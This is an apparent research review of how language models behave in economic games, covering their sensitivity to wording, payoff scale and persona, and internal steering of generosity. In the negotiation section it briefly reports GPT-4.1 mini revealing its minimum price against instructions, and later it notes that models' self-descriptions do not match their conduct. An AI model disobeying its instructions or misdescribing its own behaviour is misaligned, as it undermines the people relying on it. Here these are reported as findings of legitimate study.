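In this game, GPT-4o gives up 45 points when it cooperates with a cooperator, and the other player gains only 35. A player who adds w times the other's payoff to their own would do this only if w were above 1.29. But that player would also cooperate after a defection, when they would give up 5 points and the other player would gain 75. GPT-4o almost never cooperated after a defection, so no single value of w fits both replies. A preference for equal outcomes fits both, because GPT-4o usually chose the action that left the two players with the same amount.

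GPT-4o's cooperation rate as a first mover couldn't have separated a liking for equality from concern for the total.

In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o proposed an equal split of 50 each 96% of the time, compared with 51% for people. Its stated expectations about responders leave it unclear whether this reflects a preference for equality or an attempt to earn more points. In one version, the alternative was to keep 80 and offer 20, and a rejection would leave each player with 10. GPT-4o expected 61% of responders to accept that offer, so making it would have earned 52.7 on average, slightly more than the certain 50. In three of the six versions, however, the equal split had the higher expected payoff given GPT-4o's expectations. The second-mover results are better evidence of a preference for equality.

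In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people returned cooperation 15% to 50% of the time, more often when it cost them less, while GPT-4o returned it 90% to 100% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may follow a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Its refusal to cooperate with defectors fits a rule of equality better, but this may depend on the prompt, because GPT-4o still cooperated after a defection when it was given the exact instructions that people received.

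Two small reasoning models from the same company, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in any role, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. A selfish player would behave this way in all three games, so these models were much more consistent than GPT-4o, although they would score near zero on a test of cooperativeness.

### Separating trust from giving

An investor in a trust game may send money because they expect some of it back or because they want the other player to have it. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) developed a way to separate these motives with three games. The first is an ordinary trust game. In the second, the trustee can't return anything, so an investor who sends 50 in the first game and 30 in the second sends 20 of the 50 because of trust. In the third, the trustee decides how much to give without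 having received a favour. If trustees return more in the first game than they give in the third, the extra amount is reciprocity.

*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that expected returns accounted for only a small part of the money sent in two early experiments. Different people played each game in these experiments, so they could measure the average effect of trust but not how much any one person trusted. One model can play all three games in separate conversations, which avoids this problem.

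Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make an incomplete comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% as a dictator but invested only 16.4% in a trust game. A player who mainly wanted the other to have more money should invest at least as much as they give, because an investment grows and some of it may come back. A preference for equality explains part of the drop, because if the money triples and nothing comes back, sending 25 out of 100 leaves both players with 75.

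*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) studied how trust changes when players meet again. It tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe models that are now very old. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, with the amount sent being tripled. In one version the players met once, in another they played six rounds, and in a third a die roll could end the game after any round. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment.

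In the one-shot game, people and all three chatbots sent about half of their points. The chatbots returned 23% to 32% of what they then held, and people returned 17%. Returning points can't earn a player anything in a one-shot game, so the chatbots' returns are better evidence of concern for the other player, or for a norm, than the amounts they sent.

Ou and colleagues define "interactive reasoning" as the ability to adjust to a partner's actions and to changes in the rules. When a partner returned 10 percentage points more, people sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely responded, and Claude sent slightly less. Like people, Claude sent more in the six-round game than in the one-shot game, but this difference vanished when a die roll could end the game. The researchers call the chatbots' interactive reasoning unstable because such patterns appeared in one version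 of the game but not in a very similar one.

Their method may have contributed to this result. For each request, a chatbot wrote both sides of five complete multi-round games or 30 one-shot games at once, so it wasn't really responding to a partner. Affonso tested newer models and gave them the history of play before each move, and many did respond to their opponents.

The researchers also divided the human participants by how much they had given in a dictator game, and the selfish and unselfish groups adjusted to their partners almost equally. Generosity was evidently a poor predictor of how people would react to another player, so a profile should measure the two separately.

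### Models that give but don't cooperate

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave eight models a dictator game, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a four-player public goods game, 100 times each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
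| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Across all eight models, cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game correlate at 0.99, while dictator giving correlates with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma at only about 0.35. Eight models, in four related pairs, are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. But DeepSeek-V3 and Claude clearly show that a model that gives more does not always cooperate more.

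Concern for others does not easily explain DeepSeek-V3's choices. Someone who gives away half their money seems to value another person's payoff about as much as their own. In this public goods game, each point contributed leaves the contributor half a point worse off and gives the other three players 1.5 points in total, so anyone who values others' payoffs more than a third as much as their own should contribute. DeepSeek-V3 kept its money 77% of the time. A learned habit of splitting money equally would explain its dictator game result without implying anything about how it plays the public goods game.

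Li and Shirado emphasise that the reasoning version of each model gave and cooperated less than the ordinary version, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Extended thinking reduced Claude's giving in the Dictator Game from 41% to 32%, but its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only from 100% to 96%.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested the connection with much newer models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models took 15 tests of preferences, some of which involved dividing money, and played three kinds of dilemma in 500 scenarios each. The dilemma prompts stated the partner's exact rule, so the models didn't have to guess what the partner would do, but preferences estimated from the tests still did not consistently predict play. A description fitted to play in one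 dilemma helped predict play in the others. However, most of the players had a persona that told them what to value, so some of this consistency may come from following the same instructions.

### Negotiating in words and in numbers

Negotiators outside the laboratory usually talk as well as make offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts, either with messages or with numerical offers alone. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time with messages and 96.4% without.

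When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order was the same when the models couldn't exchange messages, so persuasive language doesn't fully explain the differences. Removing messages raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51% for GPT-5 mini and moved the split towards the seller for two of Google's models, but five of the nine models showed no detectable change.

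The 70% figure could mean that Qwen models are tough buyers or weak sellers, because each model bargained against a copy of itself. Games against other companies' models help to distinguish the two. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to them. Its contracts as a seller also captured only 92% to 94% of the possible gains, compared with more than 98% when the other models sold to it. A generous seller would have no reason to shrink the total, so this looks more like poor bargaining than generosity. The weakest models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which is another reason not to treat every concession as generosity.

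Free conversation also allows styles that a numerical offer can't express. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an analysis of a large competition between AI negotiators, found that warmth was important for success and that dominant negotiators claimed more value. But the competitors wrote their agents' prompts, so these styles may reflect the instructions more than the models.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the models negotiated the price of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the two. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. Removing natural language changed no model's median price by more than $500.

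Here too, each model played both roles. As a seller, GPT-4.1 mini accepted the lowest price it could, and as a buyer it left the seller no gain. Shah and colleagues report that, as a seller, it often revealed its minimum price early, against instructions. Its results as a seller could look generous on their own, but its results as a buyer make it more likely that the model failed to bargain.

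## Whether a type survives a change of wording

Most of the comparisons so far changed the game, by altering the payoffs or by taking away the other player's power to refuse. A player with fixed motives can have good reasons to choose differently in a different game, so a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. Rewording a game is a stricter test. An Optimist cooperates when R is greater than T, regardless of anything else in the game. If an experimenter retells the game as a story about two cafés setting their prices but keeps the payoffs the same, an Optimist must make the same choice. A model that switches is either following a different rule or treating the story as if it changed the payoffs.

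### Forty wordings of each task

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tests portability, which is how well a model's choices under one wording predict its choices under another with the same payoffs. The study used seven tasks: the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a number-guessing game, a choice between two lotteries, and matrix games with two actions and random payoffs. Each task had 40 alternative wordings, most of them written by ChatGPT. In one version of the dictator game the money is a surprise bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project. The researchers varied the amounts at random within each wording.

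They tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first, and another model extracted their choices. The researchers then measured portability as follows:

1. Pick several wordings as sources and a different one as the target.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's choices under the source wordings from the payoff numbers alone.
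3. Fit another regression in the same way to 70% of the choices under the target wording.
4. Use both regressions to predict the other 30%, and compare the results.

If a model's choices depended only on the payoffs, the two regressions would differ only through sampling error.

### What a distance of 0.35 means

Dong and colleagues compared the regressions using total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. If a model cooperates 50% of the time under one wording and 85% under another, the distance is (0.35 + 0.35)/2 = 0.35. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

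In this study, each outcome is a pair made up of a prediction and the model's actual choice. The researchers sorted the predictions into 20 bins and calculated

TV = ½ · Σ<sub>a,b</sub> |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|

where P(a, b) is the share of test cases in which the model chose a and the source regression's prediction fell in bin b. Q(a, b) is the same share for the target regression.

The average distance was 0.349. For any method of scoring these pairs from 0 to 1, switching regressions would therefore change the score by at most 0.349 on average. P and Q contain the same choices and differ only in the predictions, so this distance doesn't mean that rewording changed 35% of the choices.

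A small change in behaviour can produce a large distance. Suppose a model always gives half in the dictator game under the target wording and 48% under the source wordings. The amount to divide is between $250 and $2,000, so the two predictions differ by $5 to $40. Each bin is about $43 wide, so roughly half of the predictions fall in different bins. The choices are dollar amounts that seldom repeat, so the mismatches are unlikely to cancel out, and the distance would be about 0.5.

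| Task | Possible answers | Average distance | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 2 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Matrix games | 2 | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Guessing game | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Public goods | hundreds or more | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | tens of thousands or more | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | hundreds or more | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | thousands | 0.525 | −0.044 |

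Dong and colleagues attribute the high values in the last four rows to the social nature of those tasks, which invite thoughts of fairness and reciprocity. That may be part of the explanation, but these tasks also have the most possible answers, so mismatches are least likely to cancel out. The table doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Other results in the paper suggest the practical effect was modest. The source regression's typical error was about 3% larger than the target regression's when the models answered immediately, and 1% larger when they reasoned first. Replacing the linear regressions with random forests, a more flexible method, raised the average distance to 0.611, but the error was still only about 2% larger. Flexible methods fit more of the noise in each sample, so two fits can differ more even when the model's behaviour is the same. Fitting two regressions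 to separate samples from the *same* wording would measure the distance that noise produces by itself, but the paper reports no such baseline.

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a simpler analysis, in which Dong and colleagues predicted choices from the payoffs and then added a label for the wording. On average, the label explained another 7.6% of the variance when models answered immediately and 3.4% when they reasoned first. In the matrix games, reasoning reduced the figure from 18.4% to 1.7%. The stories for these games gave the actions names such as "keeping prices high" regardless of the payoffs, which were random. Models that answered immediately may have followed the names, while those that reasoned were more likely to compare the payoffs.

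Reasoning increased the distance in the ultimatum game, where the models often wrote about fairness. What counts as a fair share depends on the story, so reasoning could make a model's offer depend more on the wording. The effect also differed between models. In the trust game, reasoning lowered the distance by 0.136 for the larger Llama model and raised it by 0.120 for the smaller one.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, had distances of 0.049 in the lottery task, 0.129 in the guessing game and 0.049 in the matrix games, close to the best results from the other models. But the researchers didn't test it on the dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games, so it may not be as steady when deciding how to treat someone else.

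### People respond to wording too

Changing one's choice after a rewording can be reasonable. In the ultimatum wordings, the other player is "a collaborator who was also involved in the work", and in one version the money is an advance for a book the two players wrote together. A co-author may have a right to half the advance. In the trust wordings, the other player is a business partner who co-owns the company.

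This limits what we can conclude from low portability. Dong and colleagues show that a model which always does what its user wants must be portable, but they assume that the user has one best choice for each set of payoffs, whatever else the description says. A user who wants the model to treat a co-author differently from a stranger breaks that assumption. This objection is weaker for the dictator game, where the recipient is the same anonymous person in all the alternative wordings and only the source of the money changes.

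Wording affects people in most of the same games. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which it changed contributions to public goods, behaviour in trust games and rejections of ultimatum offers. Responders turned down more offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The best-known case is an experiment by Liberman and colleagues, also described in *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024). People cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game. Players' reputations among people who knew them didn't predict whether they cooperated or defected.

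Other rewordings have had little or no effect on people in some games. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, labelled the actions "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some players and "A" and "B" for others. The moral labels made players punish defectors more, but increased cooperation only when the players' partners could punish them. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, described the choice as either giving or taking, which changed behaviour and beliefs in the Prisoner's Dilemma but had no effect in the dictator game.

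One explanation is that wording changes what people expect others to do. Mieth and colleagues cite two studies that found stronger wording effects when players were uncertain about their partner's choice. In the dictator game, the recipient makes no choice, so expectations can't affect what a selfish player does. But wording can still change what seems right. *The power of moral words* (2019) found that morally loaded names for the actions affected dictators' decisions.

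Neutral wording doesn't solve the problem either. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* argues that people who receive only the rules of a game supply their own associations with real life, and that this adds to the differences between players. The actions in Barcelona were just two colours, so some of the types found there may reflect what each player thought the game resembled. Dong and colleagues tested only models. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to test people on the same 40 wordings and check whether those who give most under one wording also give most under the others.

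### The same payoffs in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the game even less than a new story does. It leaves every best reply and equilibrium unchanged, and it doesn't introduce collaborators or business partners.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The prompts were in English or Vietnamese and assigned each player a cooperative or selfish personality. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Pairs of cooperative players also behaved differently in the two languages, with GPT-4o and Mistral Large strongly favouring defection in Vietnamese.

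Many of the same researchers ran a larger experiment with newer models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,000 games, with ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 and five languages.

| Model | Cooperation at its least cooperative scale | Cooperation at its most cooperative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
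| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another, so even their ranking depended on the units. The language that produced the most cooperation also differed from model to model. Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between scales, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward.

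People also respond to the stakes, but Han and colleagues note that these effects are usually modest and tend to go in the same direction within a game. The models moved in different directions, and most of the change happened when the payoffs were small, often fractions. Kundu and colleagues multiplied whole-number payoffs by 3 or 10, let the models reason, and saw hardly any change.

Some of this apparent change in cooperation may be confusion about the payoffs, which are penalties for the players to minimise:

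| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Player chooses B** | 10 | 2 |

A is the dominant choice, so the researchers count it as defection and B as cooperation. But if a model treats the numbers as points to collect, B becomes dominant. If the model is selfish, it would then choose B, and the researchers would record cooperation.

The effects of the assigned personalities fit this explanation. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated *more* when the prompt told them to be selfish than when it told them to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The faulty Arabic and Chinese prompts can't be the whole cause, because errors in two of the five languages could create an average gap of at most 40 percentage points, whereas Qwen's gap at the smallest scales was 91. Huynh and colleagues had also suspected that Claude 3.5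 Haiku was maximising its penalties in one condition. If confusion is the cause, the cooperation rates are weak evidence of what the models value, but they would still mislead anyone who relied on a single set of units.

### Frontier models with and without a story

Cobben and colleagues went much further than a change of units. They gave models stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether a defence minister should limit autonomous weapons, and then gave them only the payoff tables, with the actions labelled A and B. This is how often two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt means that both cooperated:

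| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: story → table | Stag Hunt: story → table | Chicken: story → table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% → 0% | 70% → 90% | 92% → 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% → 0% | 31% → 40% | 91% → 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% → 0% | 85% → 88% | 91% → 93% |
| GPT-4o | 79% → 29% | 72% → 43% | 88% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% → 8% | 84% → 22% | 87% → 82% |

Given the stories, Claude 4.5 Opus looks Trustful, cooperating in most games of every kind. Given bare tables, it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually cooperates in the other two games. Gemini 3 Flash plays almost identically with bare tables, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the rates at which pairs of each model cooperate differ by 80 percentage points. A researcher who used only bare tables would miss this difference.

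However, the stories are not exact rewordings, because they describe the outcomes without numbers and many of those outcomes would affect people outside the game. An arms race, for example, can harm civilians. Someone who cares about such harm could consistently limit weapons and still defect when only points are at stake. The change in Opus's behaviour is therefore strong evidence against a type defined over the payoffs in the table, but not against a lasting concern for consequences.

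Cobben and colleagues also tested a version that kept the stories and added the numerical payoffs. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding the payoffs reduced the rate of reaching the best total outcome by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o barely changed. For those two, nearly all of the fall in cooperation from the stories to the bare tables must come from removing the story.

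Smaller changes of wording can also matter. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) measured how much suggesting an amount made models more likely to choose it in two group games. In one game, the suggestion raised that probability by 0.15 when the prompt framed it as permission, and by 0.32 to 0.43 under three other wordings. The permission wording weakened cooperative suggestions as much as harmful ones, so it didn't simply make the models more cooperative. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports that describing four dilemmas as sharing between friends rather than as business raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because the analysis relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

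Training a model to reason doesn't reliably protect it from the effects of wording. In *SODE* (2026), wording that encouraged players to think about the long term kept a reasoning model's cooperation higher and steadier with a generous partner, but hardly affected a model without that training. Unlike a neutral rewording, this prompt contained advice, so the reasoning model may just have followed it more closely.

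### How much one prompt can establish

A profile from one prompt describes how a model plays under that prompt. Repeating the prompt makes the description more precise but doesn't show whether the model would play the same way under different wording. When Cobben and colleagues repeated their scenarios, Opus gave the same answer about 96% of the time, yet its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma reversed when they removed the story.

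Testing more wordings reduces the uncertainty, just as adding games to a battery does. The wordings should resemble those the model will be given in use, since an average over abstract tables could be very precise and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in negotiations.

An average can also hide how a player's choices depend on the situation. Opus's rates of 98% and 0% average 49%, which describes its play in neither condition. It may cooperate if the outcomes affect people in the story and defect if they are only points, an if-then pattern like those that Mischel and Shoda found in children. A researcher could test this by adding a harmed bystander to the bare table, or by removing only the harm from the story, and predicting Opus's choices in advance. If the predictions were right, Opus would have a consistent disposition, but payoff tables alone could not reveal it.

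## Giving a model a type, and looking for one inside it

Experimenters can also change a model's play on purpose by telling it what kind of player to be. If one sentence in the prompt can turn a cooperator into a defector, it isn't obvious that the model had a type of its own. Some researchers have instead looked inside models for whatever makes them generous.

The first attempts used short character sketches. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a cunning strategist. The models cooperated in 67% of rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when given altruistic roles and in 41% when given selfish ones, so even these early models made choices that roughly fit the character described. But nobody knows how often a selfless philanthropist should cooperate, so an experiment like this can check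 only the direction of the effect.

### Lending a model a person's values

Saponara and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the social value orientations of real people. Their data covered 326 people who had taken the slider test and played one of two versions of the Centipede game, so they could compare the models' choices with human ones.

In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever stops takes three-quarters of it and leaves the rest to the other player.

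| Turn | Who decides | A gets if the game stops here | B gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes at the sixth turn, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 each in the "fair-end" version.

A selfish B would stop at the sixth turn, because 180 is more than B would get from either ending. A selfish A who foresees this would stop at the fifth turn and take 150 instead of 60. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so in equilibrium A stops at the first turn and the players get 30 and 10. Both would earn more if they passed three times and then stopped.

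Passing early is weak evidence of generosity. At the first turn, a selfish A who passes gets 20 if B stops and can take 90 if B passes, so passing is worthwhile if the chance of B passing is above one in seven. The sixth turn gives better evidence because nobody moves afterwards, so expectations about the other player can't matter. In the fair-end version, B gives up 40 points by passing and A gains 80, so a player who adds w times the other's payoff to their own should pass only if w is above 0.5. In the zero-end version, passing would leave both players with nothing, so both generous and selfish players should stop.

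The researchers recorded how likely each of eight models was to stop at each turn when it answered immediately, without reasoning. With no orientation in the prompt, these were the clearest patterns:

| Model | Default play |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B | Almost certain to stop at most turns |
| GPT-5.4 | Certain to stop from the third turn on |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B | Less likely to stop at the fourth turn, and at the sixth turn of the fair-end version |
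| GPT-5.1 | Always passed in the fair-end version; much more likely to stop in the second half of the zero-end version |

GPT-5.1's default play looks like concern for the other player or for equality. It passed at the sixth turn when that led to an equal split, and tended to stop late in the game when passing to the end would have left both players with nothing. Most of the models played much the same way whichever ending the game had, while people changed their play to suit the ending.

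To convey an orientation, the researchers prompted the model with one person's choices on the six items of the slider test, taken from the human sample, followed by that person's score and category. They told the model that these were its own choices and that it "must act accordingly during other tasks". In another version, they asked the model to predict what a person who made those choices would do. They repeated this for all 56 patterns of choice in the sample and averaged the results, giving common patterns more weight.

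This brought the models closer to people. The average gap between a model's chance of stopping and people's fell from 46 to 28 percentage points in the fair-end version and from 32 to 24 in the zero-end version. But a player who tossed a coin at every turn would match people better than three of the eight conditioned models in the fair-end version and six in the zero-end version.

Part of the improvement may come from averaging over 56 different prompts. Several models were almost certain to stop at most turns, and averaging tends to pull such extreme play towards the middle, which is closer to how people play. A model can also match human play closely without much understanding of the game. The closest match in the fair-end version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had less than a 23% chance of answering all six comprehension questions correctly.

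The way the choices varied with the orientation is better evidence. In the curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models, raising the score from an individualist's 8° to a prosocial 37° lowers the chance of stopping at the sixth turn of the fair-end version from 54% to 33%. In the zero-end version, the same change raises it slightly, from 90% to 93%. A model that treated "prosocial" as an order to pass would have passed more in both. As a group, these models seem to have treated the orientation as a motive and applied it to the payoffs, much as GPT-4o did with a selfish personality in the experiment by Buscemi and colleagues.

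The comparison with people covers only the population as a whole. Blanco and colleagues found that a theory can predict how a group behaves and still be wrong about what each person does, and the same could be true here. A stricter test would compare the model's choices under each person's profile with the choices that person made.

### Questionnaires and choices

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider test to see whether a model's own score explained its default play. It didn't, but with eight models they could have detected only a strong relationship.

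The scores were also unstable. Listing the nine options of each item in reverse order lowered the average score but raised GPT-5.4's. The order shouldn't matter to anyone with settled preferences. GPT-5.4 also came out as self-interested when asked what it preferred, and as prosocial when asked what a participant would prefer. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone can expect others to be kinder than they are. The models' default play in the Centipede game was steadier, and changed little when the researchers swapped the labels of the players or the actions.

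*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, describes a similar mixture. Models often answer related items on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire consistently, but small changes in wording or in the order of the options shift their answers. Some models agree with both a statement and its opposite, and models tend to give socially desirable answers. The values they pick in forced-choice tests often differ from those they express in conversation.

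In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared how 24 models described themselves with what they chose. Each model rated itself on 15 statements about altruism and made 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, while the models picked the option that helped others 65.6% of the time.

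Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism, but the two percentages aren't comparable. A high rating on a seven-point scale isn't a prediction about these 17 dilemmas, and more demanding dilemmas would have widened the gap without any change in the models. The correlation between the two measures is more informative. It was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so the true value could be zero or well above the 0.30 that Balliet and colleagues found between people's social value orientation and their cooperation. The models were also advising a friend, which isn't quite the same as choosing for themselves.

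*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar result for behaviour outside games. Models gave stable descriptions of their own personalities, but these did not consistently predict their behaviour in five tasks, including tests of stereotyping and sycophancy. When a trait did predict behaviour, the relationship often differed from the one found in people. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a battery of games, even if its results are repeatable.

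### Looking for a cause inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers, change some of them while the model is running, and check whether its answer changes.

Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and the dictator game. They changed one word in the prompt to tell the model it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave away 49.1% of the money when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the lists of numbers as combinations of a few "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning. They selected 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, that differed between the two prompts in the same direction across nine versions of the wording. These were concentrated in the middle layers,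 peaking around layer 20 of 32.

To test whether the features affect the choice, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of one group of 328 features had the largest effect, lowering giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with 328 features chosen at random from those that fitted neither group lowered giving by only 0.6 points. The 328 features in the first test were relatively more active on arithmetic and logic questions than on questions about sentiment and stereotypes.

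The researchers also combined the more influential features into one direction and added it to the model's internal activity under a neutral prompt, a method called steering. They had found this direction using only the dictator game, but it also changed how the model played other games. In the trust game, the model invested 43.2% of its money when steered towards generosity, 16.4% without steering, and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved in the same directions.

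But "generosity" may be the wrong name for what this direction controls. Steering towards it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A generous responder has no reason to become more demanding, since a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. A dislike of inequality could explain the result, but a simpler possibility is that the direction partly controls how large a number the model names. In all six tests in other settings, the model answered with a number, and a larger number counted as more generous or fairer. Some of the features also make the model more likely to produce words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "50".

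Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out with three short numerical puzzles, and steering hardly changed the answers. But a puzzle has one right answer, which steering may change less easily than a choice about money. A more convincing test would ask how much the model wants to *keep*, so that a generous answer is a smaller number.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided part of this problem in a study of Qwen2.5-7B. They computed an altruism direction from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as volunteering and helping coworkers. Steering the model along this direction raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and made it cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the answer isn't a number. The direction came from everyday dilemmas and still affected several games, so this is better evidence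 of something like a general inclination to help others.

Steering away from altruism, however, had little effect, and steering strongly away from it increased offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. The model may not represent selfishness as simply the opposite of altruism.

Sun and Zhang also computed a direction for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism direction did, which suggests that the model's own generosity and its expectations of others are at least partly separate. A direction for forgiveness produced another gap between the model's words and its choices. Stronger steering made the model write more forgivingly about a partner who had betrayed it in a trust game, but send that partner less money.

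A cause of behaviour found inside a model may not be general. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that three large open models cooperated in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered immediately, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. The researchers found a direction inside Llama-3-8B that could move its choice smoothly from certain defection to almost certain cooperation.

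They also estimated which action Llama-3-8B favoured after each layer, and found that it was defection for the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, but the final layer lowered it to 39%. Llama-3-70B showed the same late rise, but its final layer lowered the probability only to 82%. The two models' opposite choices seem to come from a similar process with a different last step.

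This tendency to cooperate persisted when the scale of the payoffs changed, but disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers gave the models 48 new games with neutral labels, no model cooperated consistently in any of the dilemmas. A strategic type should depend on the payoffs, but this mechanism depends on the labels instead. Finding it therefore explains why the models cooperated in one game, but gives no reason to expect them to cooperate in another.

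### Disposition or role

Zhang and colleagues found their directions by prompting the models to be altruistic or selfish, and so did Sun and Zhang. Their results show what such an instruction changes inside a model, which may differ from what produces the model's behaviour without one.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two cases by giving models thousands of real users' questions, sometimes with a blank system prompt (the text that sets up a conversation) and sometimes with one containing an instruction to prioritise a value such as security or benevolence. For each case, they computed the internal direction that separated answers expressing the value from answers that didn't.

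The default and prompted directions for the same value overlapped. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, steering Qwen2.5-7B along the default direction raised its score for the value by 1.74 points on average, and steering along the prompted direction raised it by 2.21. The researchers then removed the part that the two directions shared from each of them. The default direction's effect fell to 0.47 points, and the prompted direction's to 1.62. Most of the default direction's effect therefore depended on the part it shared with the prompted direction.

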